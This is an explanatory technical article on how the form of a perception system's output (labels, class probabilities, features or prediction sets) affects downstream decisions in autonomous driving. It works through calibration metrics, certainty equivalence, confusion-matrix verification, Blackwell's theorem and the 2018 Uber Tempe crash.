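# How the Form of Perception Outputs Affects the Reliability of Downstream Decisions

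## What a perception system can pass to a decision-maker

A perception system converts sensor data, such as camera images or laser scans, into a description of the world that another program can use. Image classifiers, object detectors and map estimators are all perception systems, and most of them today are neural networks. They rarely act on the description themselves. In a self-driving car, for example, a detector finds the objects and a planner uses its output to choose speed and steering. The description is called the *intermediate output*, and the component that acts on it is the *downstream agent*, which may be a planner, a controller, a learned policy or a language model. Engineers can choose the form of the intermediate output, and their choice affects how often the downstream agent takes the right action.

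*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical driving system as a chain of three layers. Perception estimates what surrounds the car and where the car is, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, and a decision layer turns the forecasts into motor commands. Mistakes in one layer are passed on to the next. The paper's example is the first death in a car under assisted driving, in which the perception component misclassified the white side of a trailer as bright sky and the error carried through to the motion planner.

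### Four forms of output

Suppose a car is driving at night towards a tall, narrow shape at the edge of the road. It may be a pedestrian, or it may be a signpost. The car's perception system could give the planner any of the following:

- A *hard label*: a single category or value, with no statement of how sure the perception system is. Here it is "signpost".
- *Class probabilities*: one number per possible category, adding up to one. Here they are signpost 0.7, pedestrian 0.2, shadow 0.1.
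- *Learned features*: the internal numerical representation that a network computes before it produces a readable answer. Here that might be several hundred numbers, none of which means "pedestrian" on its own.
- A *prediction set*: a list or region of possible answers that contains the truth with a stated frequency. Here it might be "signpost or pedestrian", from a method whose sets contain the right answer 95% of the time.

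Three of these come from successive stages of the same computation. In the general model set out in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024), a standard classifier computes features, converts them into class probabilities, and then picks the class with the largest probability. Each conversion discards information. A decision-maker can work out the label from the probabilities but can't recover the 0.2 from "signpost". Adding a confidence score to the label recovers only part of this information, because "signpost, 0.7" doesn't show how the other 0.3 is divided between a person and a shadow. The prediction set includes the pedestrian but omits the pedestrian's probability.

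Extra information helps only if it is correct and the planner can use it, so the planner should not necessarily get the earliest and richest form.

### What the planner does with a probability

Suppose braking has a loss of 1, for the delay and the jolt, driving into a pedestrian has a loss of 100, and driving past a signpost has a loss of 0. Suppose also that braking always prevents the collision. If the probability of a pedestrian is $p$, driving on has an expected loss of $100p$ and braking always has a loss of 1, so the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds 0.01.

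When the probability of a pedestrian is $p = 0.2$, driving on has an expected loss of 20, while braking has an expected loss of 1. But a perception system that reports a pedestrian only when $p > 0.5$ will output "no pedestrian", and a planner that relies on this label will drive on.

The error comes from setting the threshold at 0.5. If the engineers had set it at 0.01, the label would have led to the same action as the probability. But to choose the right threshold in advance, they need to know the losses, which change with the situation. With a lorry close behind, braking might carry a loss of 30. The threshold then rises to 0.3, and the car should keep going at a probability of 0.2. The planner can adjust to this if it receives the probability, but not if it receives only a label based on the losses the engineers assumed.

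Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If the probabilities are right, the best threshold is the harm from acting divided by the harm from failing to act when action was needed, here 1/100. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore suit a car only if braking were half as harmful as hitting someone. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, makes the same assumption because it treats every mistake as equally harmful. Yet when Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

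### Calibration and how to measure it

All of this relies on *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. *Overconfidence* is the common failure in which the stated probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies justify. Calibration is a property of many cases together. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a classifier that gives ten images a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated on those ten, even though its confidence differed from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) by 0.3 or 0.7 on every image.

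Miscalibration does harm only when it moves a probability across the decision threshold. Canal and colleagues give the example of a gamble worth taking above 25% confidence, where the exact figure hardly matters once it is well above or below 25%. Similarly, the car brakes whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.6, because both are far above its threshold of about 0.01. Its probabilities need to be accurate near that threshold, and the usual measures of calibration differ in how well they check this.

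*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, often 10 to 20 of them. It then averages the gap between the mean stated probability $\bar{c}_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar{y}_b$ in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

The *Brier score* is the average of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the thing was there and 0 if not. *Negative log-likelihood*, or log loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better for all three.

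Two models process a large batch of images, 2% of which show a pedestrian. One model outputs 0.02 for every image, and the other outputs 0.002.

| | Model outputs 0.02 | Model outputs 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0199 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Planner's action | brake | drive on |
| Expected cost per image | 1 | 2 |

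The second model is wrong by a factor of ten and doubles the cost, yet its calibration error of 0.018 looks excellent. When probabilities are small, large relative errors barely affect ECE, which Lane lists among its known defects. The Brier score barely changes either, but log loss rises by more than a quarter. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score amounts to an evenly weighted average of decision costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so thresholds near 0.01 count for very little. Log loss weights each threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, which makes 0.01 count about 25 times as much as 0.5. They propose averaging only over the thresholds that could plausibly arise, which seems right for a car like this one.

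The model in the left-hand column is perfectly calibrated, but it outputs the same number for every image and so cannot tell a pedestrian from a post. ECE does not detect this. With more than two categories, the standard version of ECE also checks only the most probable one, so in the night scene it would test the 0.7 for "signpost" and ignore the 0.2 on which the braking depends. The Brier score and log loss reward telling cases apart, but each combines that ability with calibration in a single figure, so a poor score does not show which of the two is lacking. Log loss also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a single wrongly labelled test image can dominate the result.

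### Uncertainty in the scene and in the model

A probability of 0.2 can arise in two ways. The road may be dark and a parked van may hide half the figure, so that anyone looking at the image would be unsure. Or the image may be sharp but show something unlike the training data, such as a person in a bulky costume, so that the network has no good basis for any number. In the standard terms, which McAllister and colleagues use, the first case is one of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation. The second is one of *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself and indicates how familiar the input is.

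It would help a planner to distinguish these two cases, but class probabilities alone do not separate them. In the dark, the 0.2 may be well calibrated, and slowing down for a better view makes sense. With the costume, the 0.2 is suspect, because good calibration on familiar images is little evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, though textbooks often say that it does and that only the aleatoric kind remains. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of non-aleatoric uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot reduce, but that one observation of a different kind removes. A rough analogue is a pair of objects that look identical to a car's camera but different to its radar. The terms are also used inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that each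 one refers to several quantities, which can conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a hypothetical learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. The distinction between uncertainty due to a hard scene and uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge still holds, but a figure for "epistemic uncertainty" is hard to interpret without the formula used to calculate it.

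### Beliefs and POMDPs

A moving car receives many images every second, so its planner needs a running estimate of the scene. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, updated as observations arrive. For the night scene, it might assign a probability of 0.05 to a pedestrian stepping into the road, 0.15 to a pedestrian standing still and 0.8 to no pedestrian. Class probabilities describe a single image, whereas a belief also reflects earlier images and how people tend to move, all combined using Bayes' rule.

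The standard model for choosing a sequence of actions when the state can't be observed directly is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies sets of states, actions and observations, along with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the cost of each action in each state. At every step, the agent chooses an action based on its belief, incurs the cost, receives an observation and updates its belief. It aims to minimize the expected total cost over time, which can change the best action for the car. Easing off the accelerator for half a second has a low cost and brings a clearer image. A POMDP accounts for the value of that image, which the one-step calculation above leaves out.

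### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Improving a detector may not make the form of its output unimportant, partly because standard detection scores ignore the consequences of errors. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane counts the same as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) converted each error on two public driving datasets into the braking or steering it would demand. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. Some of the others were serious, including a phantom object that lasted 19 seconds and, by their estimate, would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second. They did not run a planner, so these figures are estimates of consequences.

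A perception error also matters only if it changes the action. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran one detector at low and high resolution and gave both outputs to the same braking controller. Over 3,376 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, the higher resolution changed the controller's loss in only 273. Across several datasets and planners, 34–62% of the upgrades that changed the loss made it worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed, which any detection score would count as a gain. But the system wrongly estimated that the bus was in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. In decision theory, more information cannot hurt, on average, an agent that makes the best use of it. But this controller applied a fixed rule to a list of objects and had no way to account for possible error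 in the bus's position.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) gave the same planner different predictive models of a toy world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two of the models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other, because the first model's errors were in details that no decision depended on. These models predicted future states and were not perception systems, but any score that adds up errors without considering their effect on decisions can hide the same kind of difference.

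Errors also build up over time. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. In the NTSB's timeline, the label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times, then changes to "bicycle", back to "other" and to "bicycle" again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and nearly always predicted that the object would stay where it was, even though she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The system did not predict a path fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer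 steer around her, and the software was designed to delay braking for another second to guard against false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, so the labels do not explain the death by themselves. Uber has since changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

Revealing a failure of this kind takes a *closed-loop test*, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next, so that errors can build up. Tests on separate images cannot reveal it, and neither can *open-loop tests*, which replay a recorded drive and compare the planner's choices with the human driver's. Open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between a planned path's distance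 from the recorded one and the quality of closed-loop driving. An open-loop score that took safety into account correlated much better, at 0.90, but still ranked some methods in the wrong order.

Less perception can lead to better decisions in closed-loop tests too. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert imaginary objects into the planner's scene to find where an unseen object would change its action. They then run the high-resolution detector only in those places and on the detections that the current action depends on. On 155 simulated braking routes, this method produced 3.07 needless hard-braking events per run using about a fifth of the pixels, compared with 3.97 for high resolution over the whole image.

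## The case for passing a single answer

A single answer is the smallest output a perception system can pass on. It may be a hard label or a *point estimate*, which is one number, such as a position, with no margin of error. This is enough for some decisions. A small output also lets engineers calculate in advance how often the whole system will break a safety rule.

### One decision with fixed costs

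On the dark road, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.01. A label indicating whether the probability is above or below 0.01 is therefore enough for the planner to make the decision. The table gives the expected loss in five scenes, again with a loss of 1 for braking and 100 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Label cut at 0.5 | Label cut at 0.01 | Full probability |
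|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 removes all of the avoidable loss, so passing the full probability would not reduce the loss any more. For any single choice between two actions whose losses are known and fixed, a single answer with the right threshold works as well as the full probability.

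The label doesn't need to come from calibrated probabilities. Suppose a badly calibrated detector outputs 0.0004 for images of which 1% contain a pedestrian. As long as higher scores go with more pedestrians, engineers can try a range of thresholds on test images and choose 0.0004 because it gives the lowest total loss. They could use the same images to recalibrate the probabilities, so the label leads to no better decisions, but it saves a step and only the scores near the threshold have to be right. Label-only outputs also give an attacker less information, which is why some designers treat them as a defence.

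The argument fails once a second component uses the same label but needs a different threshold. Suppose the car can also call a remote operator, which is worthwhile only when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.3. The label, with its threshold of 0.01, is the same whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.9, so the car must call in both cases or in neither. The detector could send a second label with a threshold of 0.3, but each additional component or action, such as slowing slightly, would need its own threshold, and labels for many thresholds amount to a rounded probability.

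The same problem arises when the harm from each kind of error changes with the situation, as with the lorry close behind. The planner could send its current threshold to the detector and get back a label based on that threshold, which would restore the best action. But the detector would then need reliable probabilities at every threshold the planner might send, so passing a label would no longer save calibration work.

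Labels also lose information when the planner has to combine evidence. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, and the camera and the radar each pick up a faint sign that is six times as likely when a pedestrian is present as when none is. Given either sign alone, the probability of a pedestrian is about 0.006, so both sensors send "no pedestrian" and the car drives on. If the sensors err independently, the two signs together are 36 times as likely when a pedestrian is present, and the probability rises to about 0.035. Driving on then has an expected loss of 3.5, compared with 1 for braking. The same problem arises with successive images from one camera, so a threshold that suits a single decision may not suit a sequence of them.

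### Certainty equivalence

For point estimates there is a theorem, from a branch of control theory called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. Take a controller that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Let $x_t$ be the car's offset from the centre at time $t$ and $u_t$ the steering correction. The offset changes by a linear rule:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are known constants and $w_t$ is a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The sensor reads the offset with some error. Both the disturbance and the sensor error are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve. The controller tries to keep the quadratic function $x^2 + ru^2$ small over time, where $r$ sets the penalty on steering.

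Suppose the controller's belief about the current offset has mean $m$ and variance $P$, and the disturbance has variance $W$. The expected cost, counting the next offset and the steering that leads to it, is

$$(am + bu)^2 + ru^2 + a^2P + W$$

Uncertainty appears only in the last two terms, and steering changes neither. The best correction is $u = -abm/(b^2 + r)$, the same as if the offset were known to be exactly $m$. With $a = b = r = 1$, an estimated offset of 0.4 metres calls for a correction of 0.2 metres back towards the centre, whether the estimate is accurate to one centimetre or thirty. Over many steps the multiplier changes, but the best correction still doesn't depend on the uncertainty, because steering shifts the belief without making it wider or narrower. The controller can therefore treat its best estimate as the truth without doing any worse, a property called *certainty equivalence*.

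The estimate itself does depend on the uncertainty. In LQG control it comes from a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the offset and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. The correction moves the estimate a fraction $K = P^-/(P^- + V)$ of the way from the prediction to the reading, where $P^-$ is the variance of the prediction and $V$ that of the sensor noise. Suppose the filter predicts 0.1 metres, the sensor reads 0.5 and $V$ is 0.03. If $P^-$ is 0.09, then $K$ is 0.75 and the new mean is 0.4. If $P^-$ is 0.01, then $K$ is 0.25, the new mean is 0.2 and the steering correction is half as large. A filter that tracks several quantities keeps a *covariance matrix*, which also records how their errors are correlated.

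So the theorem supports passing a single number from the filter to the controller, but not from a neural network to the filter. The filter also needs $V$, which can vary because a camera's errors may be far larger at night than at noon.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. If the noise is not Gaussian, the controller still needs only the mean, though the Kalman filter may no longer be the best way to compute it. If the cost is not quadratic, the mean is generally not enough. Suppose there is a kerb 0.5 metres to the right, touching it costs 100, slowing down to avoid it costs 1, and the estimated offset is zero. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 metres, the chance of touching the kerb is below one in a million. At 0.3 metres it is about 5%, and the car should slow down even though the mean is the same. Uncertainty about the steering also matters. On a road that may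 be icy, the best controller corrects more gently than it would based on the mean alone. Finally, the LQG model assumes that no action improves the view, so a controller built on it will not slow down to get a clearer image.

Certainty equivalence is a good argument for using point estimates in lane keeping, where corrections are small and errors do harm gradually, but it gives little support for passing a single answer about whether a shape at the roadside is a person.

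### From a confusion matrix to the chance of breaking a rule

Engineers can prove that a controller obeys a rule such as "stop for pedestrians" if its information about the world is correct. Perception errors undermine the proof, and engineers can't verify the detector separately because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) avoids this problem by using a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class.

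A controller that receives labels has only a few possible inputs, and the confusion matrix supplies the probability of each. The car then becomes a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. If the true class is $x$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y \in O(s,s')} C(y, x)$$

where $C(y,x)$ is the chance that the classifier gives the label $y$, and $O(s,s')$ contains the labels that make the controller move from $s$ to $s'$.

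For example, a car might have two states, approaching and braking, with a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. The detector labels a real pedestrian correctly 90% of the time and runs three times before it is too late to stop. The controller brakes at the first "pedestrian" label and keeps braking.

| Current state | Chance of approaching next | Chance of braking next |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.1 | 0.9 |
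| Braking | 0 | 1 |

The car breaks the rule only if it is still approaching after three looks, which has a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Now suppose the controller follows the latest label, releasing the brake whenever the label changes to "empty". The second row becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and the car fails whenever the last look is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1. With the same detector, the car fails a hundred times as often. On an empty crossing, however, the first controller does worse. If the detector gives false alarms 2% of the time, the first controller brakes needlessly in $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, of approaches, while the second is still braking after the last look in 2%.

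The figure of 0.001 is correct only if the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next. If an odd costume causes an error in every image, the probability of failure is closer to 0.1.

Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain gives the same probability as the system it models if wrong labels are the only source of chance. In their example, a car moves along a road of 65 cells and changes speed by at most one unit per step. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian stands beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. Their illustrative confusion matrix gives a pedestrian the right label two times in three. A car that starts at a speed of 10 must slow down at nine steps in a row and then label the pedestrian correctly at the final step. The label "other object" also slows the car, so each of the nine steps succeeds with a probability of 12/15. The chance of stopping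 in the right place is $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 9%, which would be hard to guess from the classifier's accuracy alone.

They also traded the detector's *recall*, the share of pedestrians it labels as pedestrians, against its *precision*, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop both for pedestrians and when nothing was there, so maximizing either measure could not satisfy all the rules. The same calculation can be used to choose the threshold for a label when one decision follows another and the simple cost ratio no longer determines it.

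An ordinary confusion matrix can distort such a calculation because it averages over situations that matter differently to the planner. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray use a separate matrix for each band of distance. They also replace labels for individual objects with statements the planner acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian". If five people wait at a crossing and the detector finds each with a probability of 0.9, it finds all five only 59% of the time, but detecting any one of them is enough reason for the car to stop. Applying these matrices to a standard object detector on the nuScenes data produced less pessimistic safety estimates. The analysis assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that the car has the exact position of each object.

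Averaging can also make a system look too safe. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 18% at night, and half the driving is at night. Its average miss rate is 10%, which gives the earlier figure of 0.001 for three misses in a row. The true figure is the average of $0.02^3$ and $0.18^3$, or about 0.003. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with this by building a separate perception model for each environmental condition before combining it with the controller and the vehicle. The matrix is also only an estimate from limited test data. Badithela and colleagues point to another group's extension, which puts confidence intervals on the probabilities and applies the method to guiding aircraft along taxiways.

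### Adding one check to the label

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov chains to design a controller as well as to verify one. Its method, DeepDECS, runs one or more checks on each label while the system operates. One check tests whether the classifier's largest probability, after recalibration, is at least 0.8. Another tests whether a small change to the input could change the label. DeepDECS builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of check results, then searches for controllers that base their actions on both the label and those results.

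In their main example, a robot must decide at each waypoint whether to go on or wait, because another moving machine may hit it. They tested the robot's classifier on 49,000 inputs using only the confidence check, and their counts give the following frequencies.

| Label and result of the check | Inputs | Share truly on a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear", passed | 25,275 | 0.7% |
| "Clear", failed | 8,924 | 4.0% |
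| "Collision", passed | 3,568 | 65% |
| "Collision", failed | 11,233 | 25% |

Suppose the robot should proceed only when the chance of a collision is below 1%. Overall, 1.6% of "clear" labels are wrong, so a robot that receives only the label would always have to wait. With the check, it can proceed after more than half of all inputs. These percentages hold only if collision courses are as common in use as in the test data, where they made up 11% of inputs.

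Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controllers worse and may make them better. The proof assumes that the test data represent real use. Each extra check also doubles the number of confusion matrices, so each matrix is estimated from fewer examples. But the result weakens the case for passing a label alone, since a label with a pass or fail result is already a coarse statement of probability.

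How easily a system can be verified also depends partly on current software. DeepDECS could have used a POMDP, but it used a Markov chain because the available POMDP tools could not find controllers for such complicated combinations of requirements. Better tools could therefore reduce the advantage labels have in verification.

### How labels contributed to the Tempe crash

A confusion matrix records how often labels are wrong, but not how the rest of the software responds when a label changes. That response was a large part of the failure in the 2018 Uber crash. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence for the woman pushing her bicycle across the road.

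| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
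| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. When the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions and relied on the new label's goal. The label "other" had no goal, so the software treated objects with that label as stationary.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. When the label held briefly at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would. A correct label would have helped only in part, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing only from their measured speed, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

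Class probabilities would have removed the sudden change of label that triggered each reset. But they would not have given the planner a crossing path, so they might not have solved the problem either.

A correct prediction at any point in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would have let the car stop in time, but the unstable labels and the rules attached to them took up all of that time. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from the car's speed of about 45 miles per hour takes roughly 42 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

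The events of the last 1.2 seconds had other causes. The software did not alert the operator when its one-second delay began, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe when it could not prevent one. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking immediately, within the software's own limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to the low thirties.

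Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond.

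Uber's repairs kept the labels but changed the parts of the software that depended on them. The new software retained an object's history and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It also braked without the delay, even when a crash was unavoidable, and could increase braking force four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But it also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation does not separate the benefit of keeping the history from the benefit of better recognition.

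## The case for passing probabilities

Class probabilities let each downstream agent decide how serious each kind of error is while using the same description of the scene. If the probabilities are correct and the agent makes the best use of them, no label computed from them can lead to better decisions on average. The advantage over labels is often largest when the agent has to combine information from several images or sensors.

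### Why a label cannot be worth more

Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ given the image, and $L(a,s)$ the loss from taking action $a$ in that state. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Braking and calling a remote operator needed separate labels because their losses differ, but both decisions can use the same probabilities.

A detector computes its label from the probabilities, so an agent that receives the probabilities can compute the label too and do whatever a label-only agent would have done. It can therefore always do at least as well, and it does better when one label covers scenes that require different actions.

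For example, suppose a detector outputs "signpost" for two kinds of image. The first kind makes up 90% of these images and has a 0.002 probability of containing a pedestrian. The second makes up the other 10% and has a probability of 0.08. As before, braking has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100.

| | Action on the 90% | Action on the 10% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner receives "signpost" | Drive on | Drive on | 0.98 |
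| Planner receives the probability | Drive on | Brake | 0.28 |

The first planner makes the best possible use of the label. The probability of a pedestrian averages 0.0098 across all the "signpost" images, just below the braking threshold of 0.01. A label based on whether the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.01 would serve this particular planner as well as the probability itself.

Correct probabilities are also as good as the image itself for choosing an action if $s$ includes everything the loss depends on, because the image then affects the expected loss only through $p(s)$. But how hard a car should brake depends on where the pedestrian is and which way they are walking, and "pedestrian 0.2" includes neither. A joint distribution over class, position and velocity would include both, but it would be a much larger output and harder to get right.

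### Blackwell's theorem

The argument about labels is a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he studied how to rank two sources of information that different people will use for different decisions. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the main result to sources with any number of possible signals.

The theorem treats a source of information as a table $A(x \mid s)$, which gives the chance of each signal $x$ in each state $s$. A detector's confusion matrix is a table of this kind. A second source $B$ is a *garbling* of $A$ if someone could produce its signals from those of $A$ without looking at the world again:

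$$B(y \mid s) = \sum_x M(y \mid x)\,A(x \mid s)$$

Here $M(y \mid x)$ is the chance of turning signal $x$ into signal $y$. Rounding a probability, cutting it at a threshold and adding random noise to it are all garblings. By Blackwell's theorem, $A$ is at least as valuable as $B$ to every decision-maker, whatever their losses and prior beliefs, exactly when $B$ is a garbling of $A$.

If $B$ is not a garbling of $A$, some decision-maker would do better with $B$. For example, two networks might process the same set of images, half of which show a pedestrian and half an empty road. A large network outputs only labels, which are right for 95% of the images in each group. A small network outputs a pedestrian probability of 0 for half of the empty roads and two thirds for all the remaining images, and both probabilities match the actual frequencies.

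| | Large network, labels | Small network, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss for the car (braking 1, collision 100) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average loss for a pedestrian survey (each error 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The large network's labels do not help the car. Even when the label is "empty", there is a 5% chance of a pedestrian, so the car has to brake every time. With the small network, it can drive on in a quarter of the images. A survey that only counts pedestrians does much better with the large network. Blackwell's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer probabilities to labels from the same network, but not to replace an accurate network with a weaker one that outputs probabilities.

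The *data-processing inequality* is a related result about *mutual information*, $I(S;X)$, which measures in bits how much a signal $X$ reduces uncertainty about the state $S$ on average. If a program computes $Y$ from $X$ alone, then $I(S;Y) \le I(S;X)$. So no calculation on a detector's output alone can add information about the road. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) gives a more general version of the inequality and streamlined proofs of Blackwell's theorem.

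The number of bits an output carries is a poor guide to how useful it is, though. In the example, the large network's labels carry about 0.71 bits of information about whether a pedestrian is present, and the small network's probabilities carry about 0.31, yet the car does better with the small network.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the user knows the whole table $A(x \mid s)$, which describes how the signal was produced, and uses the signal optimally. A network whose probabilities are all ten times too small has lost no information, because a planner that had this table could multiply them by ten. But a planner that uses them uncorrected may do worse than one that receives a well-chosen label. The theorem also ignores the time computation takes, which can be decisive in a car that has a fraction of a second to act.

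### Combining several looks

Suppose a detector looks at the same shape three times and outputs pedestrian probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. The prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, and the looks are independent given whether the shape is a pedestrian. If the detector converts each probability into a label at a threshold of 0.5, a majority vote goes two to one against a pedestrian.

To combine the probabilities, the planner converts each into odds and multiplies:

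$$\frac{0.45}{0.55} \times \frac{0.45}{0.55} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 0.82 \times 0.82 \times 19 \approx 12.7$$

Odds of 12.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.93. The first two looks gave probabilities close to 0.5, so they barely offset the third.

A planner that has the detector's confusion matrix can make better use of the labels than majority voting does. If labels are right 80% of the time in both classes, two votes against and one in favour give odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.2. The labels can't refine this estimate further because they don't record which looks were close to 50/50. If a lorry is close behind and the car should brake only above 0.3, a planner with the labels would drive on, while one with the probabilities would brake.

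If a single reflection fooled the detector in all three images, multiplying the odds would count it three times.

Radio engineers have long known how much this kind of rounding hurts performance. A satellite receiver measures a noisy voltage for each symbol, and a decoder then finds the message that best fits the whole sequence. In *hard-decision* decoding, the receiver first rounds each voltage to 0 or 1. In *soft-decision* decoding, it passes on a finer measurement. By 1971, engineers put the loss from rounding to two levels at about 2 decibels, so the transmitter needs nearly 60% more power for the same error rate. With eight levels, the loss falls below 0.25 decibels, or about 6% more power. Using three bits per symbol instead of one avoids most of the loss, so a coarse probability may often be enough.

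The same engineers noted that if the message has no error-correcting code, rounding each symbol to 0 or 1 loses nothing, because the receiver decides each symbol separately and has no later evidence to combine it with. In the same way, a label with the right threshold is enough for a single decision when the penalties for errors are fixed. The figures apply to noise that is close to Gaussian and independent from one symbol to the next, which describes a space link much better than it describes successive images from a car's camera.

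Gains in language processing have been smaller. In a typical pipeline, a tagger marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser uses those tags to work out which words depend on which. Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, gave a parser the probabilities of the possible tags instead of only the best tag for each word. The parser's accuracy rose from 88.51% to 88.70%. The tagger was already right for 96.25% of words, so there was little uncertainty to pass on.

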